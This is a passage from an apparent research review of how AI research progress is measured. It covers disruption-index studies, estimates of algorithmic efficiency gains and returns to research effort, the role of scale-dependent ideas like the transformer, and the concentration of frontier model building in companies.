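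Kun Tang and colleagues (not the Tang, Li and Yi of the affiliation study) measured disruption from the content of papers instead of their citations, so missing references and citation inflation don't affect their result. It extends to 2023 and is probably the best evidence in the inventory that AI papers have become less disruptive.

The patent result is harder to interpret. Companies patent uses of AI as well as new methods, so average disruptiveness can fall because more companies use deep learning in ordinary products, even if there is no shortage of new methods. Patent databases are also missing some references. When Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored references to patents from before 1976, the general decline became more modest, and the number of highly disruptive patents rose again after 2008, especially in information technology. Cao and Cai find no such recovery in AI, but they report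 averages, which can fall while the number of highly disruptive patents rises.

These studies all show AI research becoming less disruptive up to about 2014. They do not establish what happened in the next few years, when deep learning replaced many older methods, and in all but one of them the data end by 2020.

#### More recent papers

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) covers the years since 2017. It examines 36,113 accepted and rejected submissions to the ICLR conference up to 2025, counting only citations from one submission to another. The CD index hardly works in such a sparse network. It gives a score to just 35% of the papers, and most of the scores are close to 0 or 1.

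Huang therefore used a newer measure that follows chains of citations over several generations. A computer program takes random walks through the citation network and learns two lists of numbers for each paper. The list p describes the earlier work that leads to the paper, and f describes the later work that follows from it. The score is:

Δ = 1 − (f·p)/(|f||p|)

The fraction is close to 1 when a paper's past and future look alike, so a high Δ means research took a different direction after the paper. This measure was also much better than the CD index at picking out the 2% of papers that other ICLR papers cite most. A paper from that group outscores a paper from outside it 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the CD index and 50% for chance. This only partly validates the measure, because a highly cited paper isn't necessarily disruptive.

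Huang describes the trend as essentially flat. The yearly average score does not fall steadily, but it was highest in 2017, at 0.823, and lowest in 2024, at 0.747. The gap is about two thirds of the typical spread among papers from the same year. Recent papers have had less time to influence others, so their scores are less reliable. The study is good evidence against a steep decline at ICLR, but weaker evidence that nothing changed.

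Reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with Δ (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted papers had no higher Δ than rejected ones. If Δ measures disruption as intended, peer review does not select for it. Counting accepted papers would then track disruptive work no better than counting submissions.

*Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau at the University of Hong Kong, analysed 16,202 papers from four large AI conferences. The average disruption score fell in 2021 and then rose through 2023 and 2024. Nearly 60% of the sample came from a single computer vision conference. The 2024 papers also had at most about two years to collect citations, so their scores are not really comparable with those of older papers, and the result deserves little weight.

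AI writing tools could also affect the scores. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) compares papers by the same author in the same field. Signs of AI-assisted writing had almost no link to the CD index in 2022, but in 2023 and 2024, papers with more AI-assisted writing scored clearly higher. Authors may be using AI to do bolder work. The change could also come from citations, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers cite somewhat different works after they adopt AI, which can alter the index without any change in the research. A rise in AI's scores since 2023 would therefore be hard to interpret even with complete data.

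### The number of highly disruptive papers

The average disruption score can fall even if the number of highly disruptive papers does not. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) covers 41 million papers from all of science. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same for six decades. Park, Leahey and Funk had found the same stability in 2023.

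If a field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000 but still publishes 100 highly disruptive ones a year, their share drops from 1% to 0.1%, even though the field produces major changes of direction as often as before. INSEAD similarly describes breakthroughs as still happening but making up a shrinking share of the literature.

This finding partly supports both sceptical views of the surge in papers. If the number of papers measures research effort, effort has multiplied while the number of disruptive results has not, so research productivity has fallen. If most of the added papers took little effort or extend existing work only slightly, the number of papers is a poor measure of both effort and progress. The finding fits less well with the hope that many more attempts will produce at least a few more breakthroughs. It also counts against the fear that publishing more papers makes breakthroughs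 rarer.

The true number of highly disruptive papers may even have risen, and two measurement errors would hide an increase. Recent papers have longer reference lists, which push their scores towards zero and make it harder for them to count as highly disruptive. Records with missing references are more common among older papers, and if a study leaves them in, it wrongly counts some early papers as highly disruptive.

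The number of high-scoring papers could also stay stable however many good ideas researchers have. Li and colleagues cite the sociologist Randall Collins, who argued that attention is limited and only a handful of ideas can be prominent at any time. A paper gets a high score by taking the place of an older one in later reference lists. If the number of such places is fixed, the number of papers that can take one may hardly grow.

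The figures cover science as a whole, and AI could differ, since its shared benchmarks may help new methods displace old ones. A count of highly disruptive machine learning papers would be more useful than another average.

### What the index leaves out

A high disruption score means that later authors stopped citing older work, but it does not measure how much better the new work is. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* that the index captures relative innovation, in which a new answer to a question replaces an old one, as light bulbs replaced candles. They find that in practice a paper's score depends on whether the paper displaces the most-cited work in its reference list.

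This is a hard test to pass in machine learning, where a few papers receive an enormous number of citations. Suppose a paper introduces a new training method, and 1,000 later papers cite it without citing any of its references. It would normally score 1. But if it also cited the transformer paper, and 50,000 other papers cited the transformer paper over the next five years, its score would be 1,000/51,000, or about 0.02. The method may have replaced every earlier method used for the same purpose, but it still looks like a minor contribution because it did not replace the transformer. Authors could raise their scores by leaving out the famous reference.

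Much valuable research is not disruptive in this sense. In *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (2026), Leibel, Tekles and colleagues surveyed researchers about their own papers and found that disruption scores did not match the researchers' views of which papers were groundbreaking. Leibel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are not neutral judges of their own work, but they also cite an analysis of 335 papers behind the journal *Science*'s choices for "Breakthrough of the Year". About 77% of these papers addressed a known question and agreed with existing theory, and only 11% challenged the earlier literature.

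AI can improve quickly while its papers become less disruptive. Larger models, cleaner data and better-tuned training all build on existing methods, so papers about them should score low on the disruption index. A falling index is therefore compatible with the rapid gains on METR's time horizon and on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. It would be more worrying for the longer term, because if current methods reach their limits, progress will depend on replacing them, and the index is meant to detect that kind of change.

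A high score can also be misleading. When an idea becomes common knowledge, authors keep using it but stop citing its source, which makes a later paper on the subject look disruptive.

The index also lags, because a standard score requires five years of citations. At the end of 2026, the newest papers with a complete record are from 2021.

#### A test that could settle the matter

A better test for AI would use a complete set of conference and arXiv papers and take the references from the papers themselves. It would leave out editorials and any record without references. To account for longer reference lists, researchers could calculate the index from the same number of references, say ten, drawn at random from each paper. They would compare papers over equal periods after publication and report the number of highly disruptive papers along with the average score. The two camps in the Nature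 dispute disagree largely about which records to include, so it would help if they agreed on these rules before seeing the results. If scores still fell, missing references and citation inflation could not explain the decline.

Disruption can also be measured more directly, without citations, because machine learning papers usually name the model design, optimizer and data they use. Researchers could record how often a new component replaces a standard one and how long each component stays in use. If AI research is becoming less disruptive, such replacements should be getting rarer. Rerunning the old and new methods under equal conditions, as Wen and colleagues did for optimizers, would show whether each replacement was an improvement or just a change of fashion.

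## How much research effort an AI improvement costs

Citations can show that a paper displaced earlier work, but not how much it improved AI. Algorithmic efficiency is a more direct measure. It rises when researchers find better methods or training data that let AI reach the same performance with less computing power. Dividing its growth by the growth of research input gives an estimate of r, the returns to research effort.

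Most central estimates of r for AI lie between 1 and 2, so each doubling of research effort has produced between one and two doublings of efficiency. But r is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and defensible choices for them can put it well below 1 or above 4.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to pick a level of performance and record the least compute any model needed to reach it at each date. If one model needs 100 units of compute and another gets the same score a year later with 25, efficiency rose fourfold. But few models have exactly the same score, and developers often keep their compute secret. Many researchers therefore fit one equation to many models, treating compute and date as separate causes of better performance.

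Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a scaling law, which describes how performance improves with the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. (Their preferred version sets E to zero, because the data could not pin it down.) The constants a, b, p and q come from the data. The researchers then assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text:

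N_eff = N·e^(m·t) and D_eff = D·e^(n·t)

Here t is the date in years, and m and n are the yearly rates of improvement. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so better methods have the same effect as increasing compute at a rate of m + n a year. The compute needed for a fixed result therefore halves every ln 2/(m + n) years.

The team fitted this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for the same result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation, and the ten best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months (interval 1.5 to 17.6). They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up during the period, although they could have missed a modest one. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and the rest to better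 algorithms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a 2024 estimate of 2- to 6-fold a year. If that range comes from this study, it is out of date, because the study's data cover only pretraining and end before reasoning models arrived.

#### The cost of running a model

Efficiency also matters after training, because it determines how many copies of an AI system a given stock of chips can run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated this from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time, then fitted:

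log(price) = c₀ + c₁·logit(score) + c₂·t

The logit is the log-odds of a correct answer, and c₂ measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes. Among models that offered the best score for their price, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so competition should keep prices close to cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall (4.6 × 0.7) from better algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

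This figure uses 35 price observations from the most economical models, and it depends heavily on which models are included. With all 72 open-weight observations, the yearly factor is 0.85, which would mean efficiency fell slightly, although the interval of 0.43 to 1.70 also includes a rise. The narrower sample is the better guide to what developers can achieve, because the developers of many models in the wider sample prioritized speed or other abilities over cost. But 35 observations over 19 months cannot establish a precise rate.

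#### Newer and higher estimates

A 2025 study also led by Anson Ho implies faster progress. On its capability scale, better algorithms added 0.3 a year, and each unit increase in the natural log of compute added 0.168. A year of better algorithms therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.3/0.168), or about six.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold.

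In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed all of these training estimates. Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
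| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute to run a model at a fixed science score, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training compute | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Training compute for a fixed capability, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | – |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while Scher's figures also include later stages of training, which have improved a great deal since 2023. Scher also measures catch-up progress, or how little compute developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. This progress can be very fast because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept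 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

The trend is also based on only a few data points, so two models released close together can greatly change the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year, which is implausible.

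Fitting an equation to many models reduces this noise but requires assumptions that may be wrong, such as that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories that use the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that efficiency could be growing as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates, and Ho accepts that this objection is potentially devastating.

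A more basic problem is that the gain from a new method may depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design for processing text. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The researchers extrapolated to the much larger runs of 2023 to account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain since 2012. The study's 2026 abstract attributes close to 90% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to methods whose advantage grows with compute.

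A developer can therefore become more "efficient" by training a larger model with an already known method. Tadepalli calculates that without these scale-dependent gains, only a 2.6-fold improvement remains from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. However, the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations and the target was about 10^23, so the extrapolated relationship would have to hold over five further factors of ten.

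Better data could explain much of the rest. Developers now filter their training text and write some of it to teach the skills they want. Ho thinks most of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Some of that progress could also be an artefact, if models improve faster on benchmarks than on ordinary work.

Efficiency has probably more than doubled each year for developers who also kept scaling up, since several quite different methods give estimates at least that high. There is much less evidence on how fast new ideas alone would have increased it.

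### From efficiency to the returns to research effort

If A in the idea production function stands for algorithmic efficiency, its growth rate g_A is:

g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Let g_R be the growth rate of research input R. Both are continuous rates, so something that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ·ln R − β·ln A

If efficiency grows steadily, g_A is constant and the left-hand side does not change over time. The changes on the right must then cancel out:

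0 = λ·g_R − β·g_A

Rearranging this gives r as a ratio of two growth rates that researchers can measure:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Tadepalli estimates g_A as a weighted average of four annual rates. The rate for running models, 1.17, gets half the weight because Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a stock of chips could run. The other three get a sixth each: 0.99 for pretraining, 0.92 for image recognition and 0.09 for the part of progress that does not depend on scale. The average is 0.92, or a 2.5-fold gain each year.

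For g_R, Tadepalli uses staff at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's staff has grown at a rate of about 0.85 a year since the company released ChatGPT in late 2022, and headcounts across AI laboratories give about 0.88. Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 means that staff multiplied by about 2.4 each year. The estimate is then:

r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient (2^r, with r = 1.07). The 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so r could be above or below 1. The growth rates for efficiency and staff also cover different periods, since most of the efficiency estimates go back to 2012 and the staff figures start in late 2022.

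#### Ideas can get harder to find while r is above 1

Ideas can be getting harder to find even when r is above 1, because r exceeds 1 whenever β is smaller than λ. If ideas were as easy to find as before, β would be 0 and r would be infinite.

If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), an r of 1.07 implies a β of about 0.93. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate almost in half, so ideas would rapidly get harder to find. But doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, slightly more than offsetting the loss.

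On these figures, research productivity in AI has fallen steeply. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research input grows at 0.86 a year, progress per unit of input halves about every ten months, compared with about every ten years in Bloom and colleagues' figures for chipmaking. Productivity falls faster in AI partly because AI companies expand much faster than chipmakers, and partly because each doubling of effort yields less progress.

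### Published estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out several ways to estimate r and applies them to software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added an estimate for language models in a November 2025 essay for Epoch AI. The table includes both sets of results and Tadepalli's.

| Field | Source | Measure of research input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
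| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests of the program per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models and computer vision | Tadepalli | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the other two are 90% intervals.

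#### Chess

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted strength into efficiency using the project's rule that 100 rating points are equivalent to about a doubling of computing power. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

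Chess also shows that dividing one growth rate by the other can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to the whole series, they found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an r of about 0.83, a third as much.

The division works only if growth is steady. In the idea production function, a technology keeps improving even if research input stays flat, but more and more slowly. Simple division attributes all of the progress to growth in input, including the part that constant input would have produced. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from the same kind of division. The error is probably smaller there, because AI companies have grown much faster than Stockfish's testing, but three years is a short time for growth to become steady.

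The chess estimate has its own problems. Volunteers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so progress would cause effort as well as result from it. The program also improved suddenly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. And improving a chess program may be different from improving a language model.

#### Vision and language

The computer vision estimate uses only one measurement of progress, an average halving time of nine months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues combined this with broad initial assumptions about λ and β and a count of the different people who had published on the subject, and got an r of 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42). Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead and got 1.26.

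With so little data, the results depend heavily on the initial assumptions. The version that uses author counts gives a λ of 1.41, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

Estimates of r for other software vary widely. Erdil and colleagues estimate 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 1.08 for linear programming, and 3.54 for SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. All three estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

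Of the four estimates in the table, only the one for language models has an interval entirely above 1. It relies on a count of papers about language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and come largely from computer vision research. If each paper now takes less work, the true r is higher than the estimate.

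#### Separating duplication from difficulty

Steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Erdil and colleagues show that this is a serious problem in the data Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy. Productivity and research input were so closely correlated (0.974) that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

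The same figures give only weak evidence that research input affected productivity at all. If it had no effect, a pattern at least this strong would still appear about 13% of the time. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of idea difficulty therefore rests on an assumption that their data barely support, although this doesn't show that research is useless.

The chess data are better in this respect because the number of tests rose and fell while the program kept improving. The p-value is 0.004, so the link between testing and progress is unlikely to be due to chance.

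### How the answer depends on what counts as research

Changing the research input can change r more than any of these statistical refinements. Within each column of the next table, efficiency growth is fixed and only the input varies. The first results column uses Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, and the second uses Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

| Research input | Yearly growth | r if efficiency grows 2.5-fold | r if efficiency grows tenfold |
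|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23 times | 4.4 | 11 |
| Submissions to ICML, 2015–2025 | 1.28 times | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4 times | 1.07 | 2.7 |
| Staff and experimental compute at leading companies | 3.2 times | 0.80 | 2.0 |

These calculations are rough because the growth rates come from different periods, but they show that the number of papers grew more slowly than staff at the leading companies until 2025. Measuring research effort by the number of papers therefore gives a high estimate of returns.

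If ICML submissions kept doubling every year, as they did in 2026, and efficiency kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the estimate of r would eventually fall from 3.7 to about 1.3. Returns to research would then seem to have dropped sharply, even if the extra papers had nothing to do with how AI improves.

There are good arguments for both narrow and broad measures. The leading companies build on research from universities and smaller firms, so counting only their own staff leaves out part of the effort. Ho and Whitfill think the omitted part has probably grown more slowly, which would make the true r higher than estimates based on company figures. But many academic papers contribute nothing to the leading models. Erdil and colleagues add that narrow measures tend to grow much faster when a field is young, because they start from a low base. The growth rate of effective research input is probably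 somewhere between the sector's 23% and the leading companies' 136%, a range too wide to settle whether r is above 1.

#### Adding experimental compute

AI researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. Ho and Whitfill include it by treating research input as a combination of experimental compute K and staff L:

R = K^0.67·L^0.33

The exponent of 0.67 is roughly compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. A broader calculation that includes payment in shares gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill take the middle. With spending on compute growing at a rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, research input grows at:

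g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

They estimate efficiency growth at 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3.

A much larger reduction follows if staff can grow but compute cannot. Doubling the staff then raises research input by a factor of only 2^0.33, or about 1.26. Each doubling of staff yields only a third as many doublings of efficiency as a doubling of both inputs would:

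| Estimate | r when all research input grows | Return when only staff grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI, from staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Ho and Whitfill conclude that this threefold cut puts all their estimates below 1. The result matters most for forecasts in which AI systems replace human researchers, because those systems would multiply the research workforce without adding chips.

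The size of the cut depends on their equation, which assumes that extra staff can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption and, according to Tadepalli, found that staff can easily replace compute if any experiment counts, but not at all if researchers need experiments at the scale of the leading models. In the first case, the cut would be smaller than threefold. In the second, hiring more people would add nothing once compute became the limit.

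Compute for training the final models could also make every estimate of r too high. If many efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, part of g_A comes from building those larger runs rather than from research. If only the 9% a year that does not depend on scale counted as the result of research, Tadepalli's staff figures would give an r of about 0.1. That is almost certainly too low, because somebody had to invent the methods that work so well at scale, but it shows that the estimates could be much too high.

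### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of the existing data will settle these questions, so they propose experiments. One experiment would measure how much of the gain in efficiency comes from better training data. Researchers could train otherwise identical models with old and new algorithms, and on old and new data, to separate the effects of algorithms and data, which always change together in published models.

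Another experiment would give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much they discover. If Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67 is right, a team with eight times the compute and the same staff should supply four times the research input. A much smaller difference between teams would suggest that compute limits research less than its share of the budget implies.

It is also unclear whether methods that win in small training runs still win in large ones. If they usually do, laboratories can search for better algorithms with little compute, and a shortage of compute would matter less. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. This is some evidence that small-scale results don't reliably carry over, but a proper test would need training runs as large as those behind the leading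 models, which only a few companies can afford.

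## How far progress depends on a few ideas and a few laboratories

Most machine learning papers test their ideas on small models. If methods behave differently in large training runs, the number of such papers may be a poor measure of progress at the frontier. One detailed accounting suggests that two changes produced most of the efficiency gains in language model training between 2012 and 2023. Companies now build over 90% of notable AI models and disclose less about how they build them. But many of the methods in those models came from openly published papers, and the best downloadable model is only about three months behind the best closed one.

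### Two large ideas and many small ones

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports ablation experiments, in which researchers remove a component from a model, train it again and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same result. The components included RMSNorm, which keeps the signals between layers at a steady size, and schedules that vary the size of each training step. A handful of the components roughly doubled training efficiency, but most gave less than a 1.5-fold gain.

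In small training runs of about 10^15 operations, everything the team tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, and that includes the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. For changes they did not test, the researchers took estimates from earlier studies: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. Together these give:

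7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000-fold over the same period, which is 290 times as large.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to scale. If the loss of an LSTM falls with training compute C as C^−p, and the loss of a transformer falls as C^−q, the transformer's advantage is:

G = k·C^s, where s = q/p − 1

G is how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C, and k is a constant. The transformer's advantage is the same at every scale if s is 0, and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute if s is 0.3.

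At the size of 2023's training runs, the team's extrapolation gives:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The researchers compare the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

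The share is more reliable than the total, because the ICML 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total about twice as high but almost the same share. Both figures still depend on how well the team tuned its LSTMs. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and the researchers concede that better settings could shrink the transformer's lead. Poor tuning of the older method also explained many of the exaggerated gains that Wen and colleagues found for optimizers.

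A few ideas whose benefits depend on scale can look like a steady stream of discoveries. The researchers give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the study, adds that small improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from several updates to the original transformer gives a 3.5-fold gain, but a model with all of them was only 1.3 times as efficient. If each update had its own paper, every paper could be correct and the field would still have gained much less than the product of their reported gains.

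Forethought also thinks the study may understate how much depends on scale. In two other studies, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, although the estimates of its size differ widely. One is 7-fold for runs of 10^22 operations, and the other is 20-fold for runs of 10^20. If the advantage does grow with compute, mixture-of-experts is a third large idea rather than one of the small ones.

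Better data is the main rival explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model recipes between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2's data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, and their makers train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation of their result, data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. This is compatible with the transformer's dominance over the longer period, since the transformer came out in 2017. But it suggests that much of the later progress came from patient engineering, which is seldom suited to a conference paper.

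None of these studies covers reinforcement learning for reasoning, probably the most important new idea since 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that reasoning models gained the equivalent of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought expects this gain to depend on scale too, because small models learn less from such training, but it has no conclusive evidence.

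### What small experiments can find

If the best ideas only help at large scale, researchers without much compute may be unable to find them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The argument draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed well-documented model families and ran tests on small versions of GPT-2.

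Together, three methods that the team expected to work at any scale made training 3.5 times as efficient. Methods that the team expected to help only in large models made the smaller model worse and made little net difference in the larger one, which had about 165 million parameters. The experiments never reached a size at which these methods improve efficiency, so the estimates of their full benefit, such as 10- to 50-fold for the transformer, come from other people's published results. Josephson guesses that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

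This is good evidence about where the benefits appear, but weaker evidence about where researchers have to look for them. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that people may often first identify such methods in small experiments. The best example is the transformer, whose inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics chips, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

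Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than the compute used to train GPT-2, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

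However, these estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, which few university groups have.

Small experiments can overstate or understate a method's value at larger scales. Suppose method A makes training 1.3 times as efficient at every scale. Method B is only 0.8 times as efficient as the standard method at 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 6.4 at 10^21. A reviewer who sees results only at 10^18 would accept the paper on A and reject the one on B. B's authors could avoid this by also testing it at 10^16 and 10^17 operations, where it would be 0.2 and 0.4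 times as efficient. These tests would make the trend obvious and add only 11% to the compute.

Thousands of papers based on small experiments are therefore best understood as proposals. Some are valuable, but their value depends on groups with more compute testing them, and the number of such groups grows much more slowly than the number of papers. If these groups already have more proposals than they can test, doubling the number of proposals adds little.

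Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are now at true frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal an effect that a university experiment would miss. Forethought adds that large experiments require less judgment. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might still beat an LSTM 100-fold, rather than the 1,000-fold of a well-built one.

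### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

The people who write most of the papers rarely build the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities produced one, and five were joint projects. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together made up 44% of the list.

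Companies already accounted for 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, as Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023.

Companies produce a growing share of notable models but a much smaller share of publications than universities do. In 2024 universities produced 68% of AI publications and companies 11.5%. Among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, the number produced by industry alone rose from 17 in 2021 to 19 in 2022, then fell to six in 2024. These counts exclude papers that companies wrote jointly with universities. There must be some of those, since Google by itself had a part in seven of the 2024 papers. Citation counts for recent years will also change.

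Figures on compute are less informative because Stanford HAI divides the world's AI chip capacity by chip designer, with Nvidia at over 60%, and not by owner. They therefore don't show how much the leading laboratories control. Total capacity was equal to 17.1 million H100s and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The models that took the most compute to train do come from industry.

### Researchers who move to industry

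Researchers also moved in growing numbers from universities to technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook, according to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2021). Deep learning researchers were much more likely to move, and companies tended to recruit people whose papers already had a high impact.

A later study by Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) followed 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. According to Wu and colleagues, it found that the longer researchers spend in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their papers become.

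At least three things could explain why researchers' papers have less impact after companies hire them. Their work may have got worse. Companies may hire people just after their greatest success, in which case their next papers would probably have had less impact wherever they worked. Or the researchers may still have important ideas but keep them inside the company and publish the rest. A method that improves a product used by hundreds of millions of people earns no citations if nobody writes it up.

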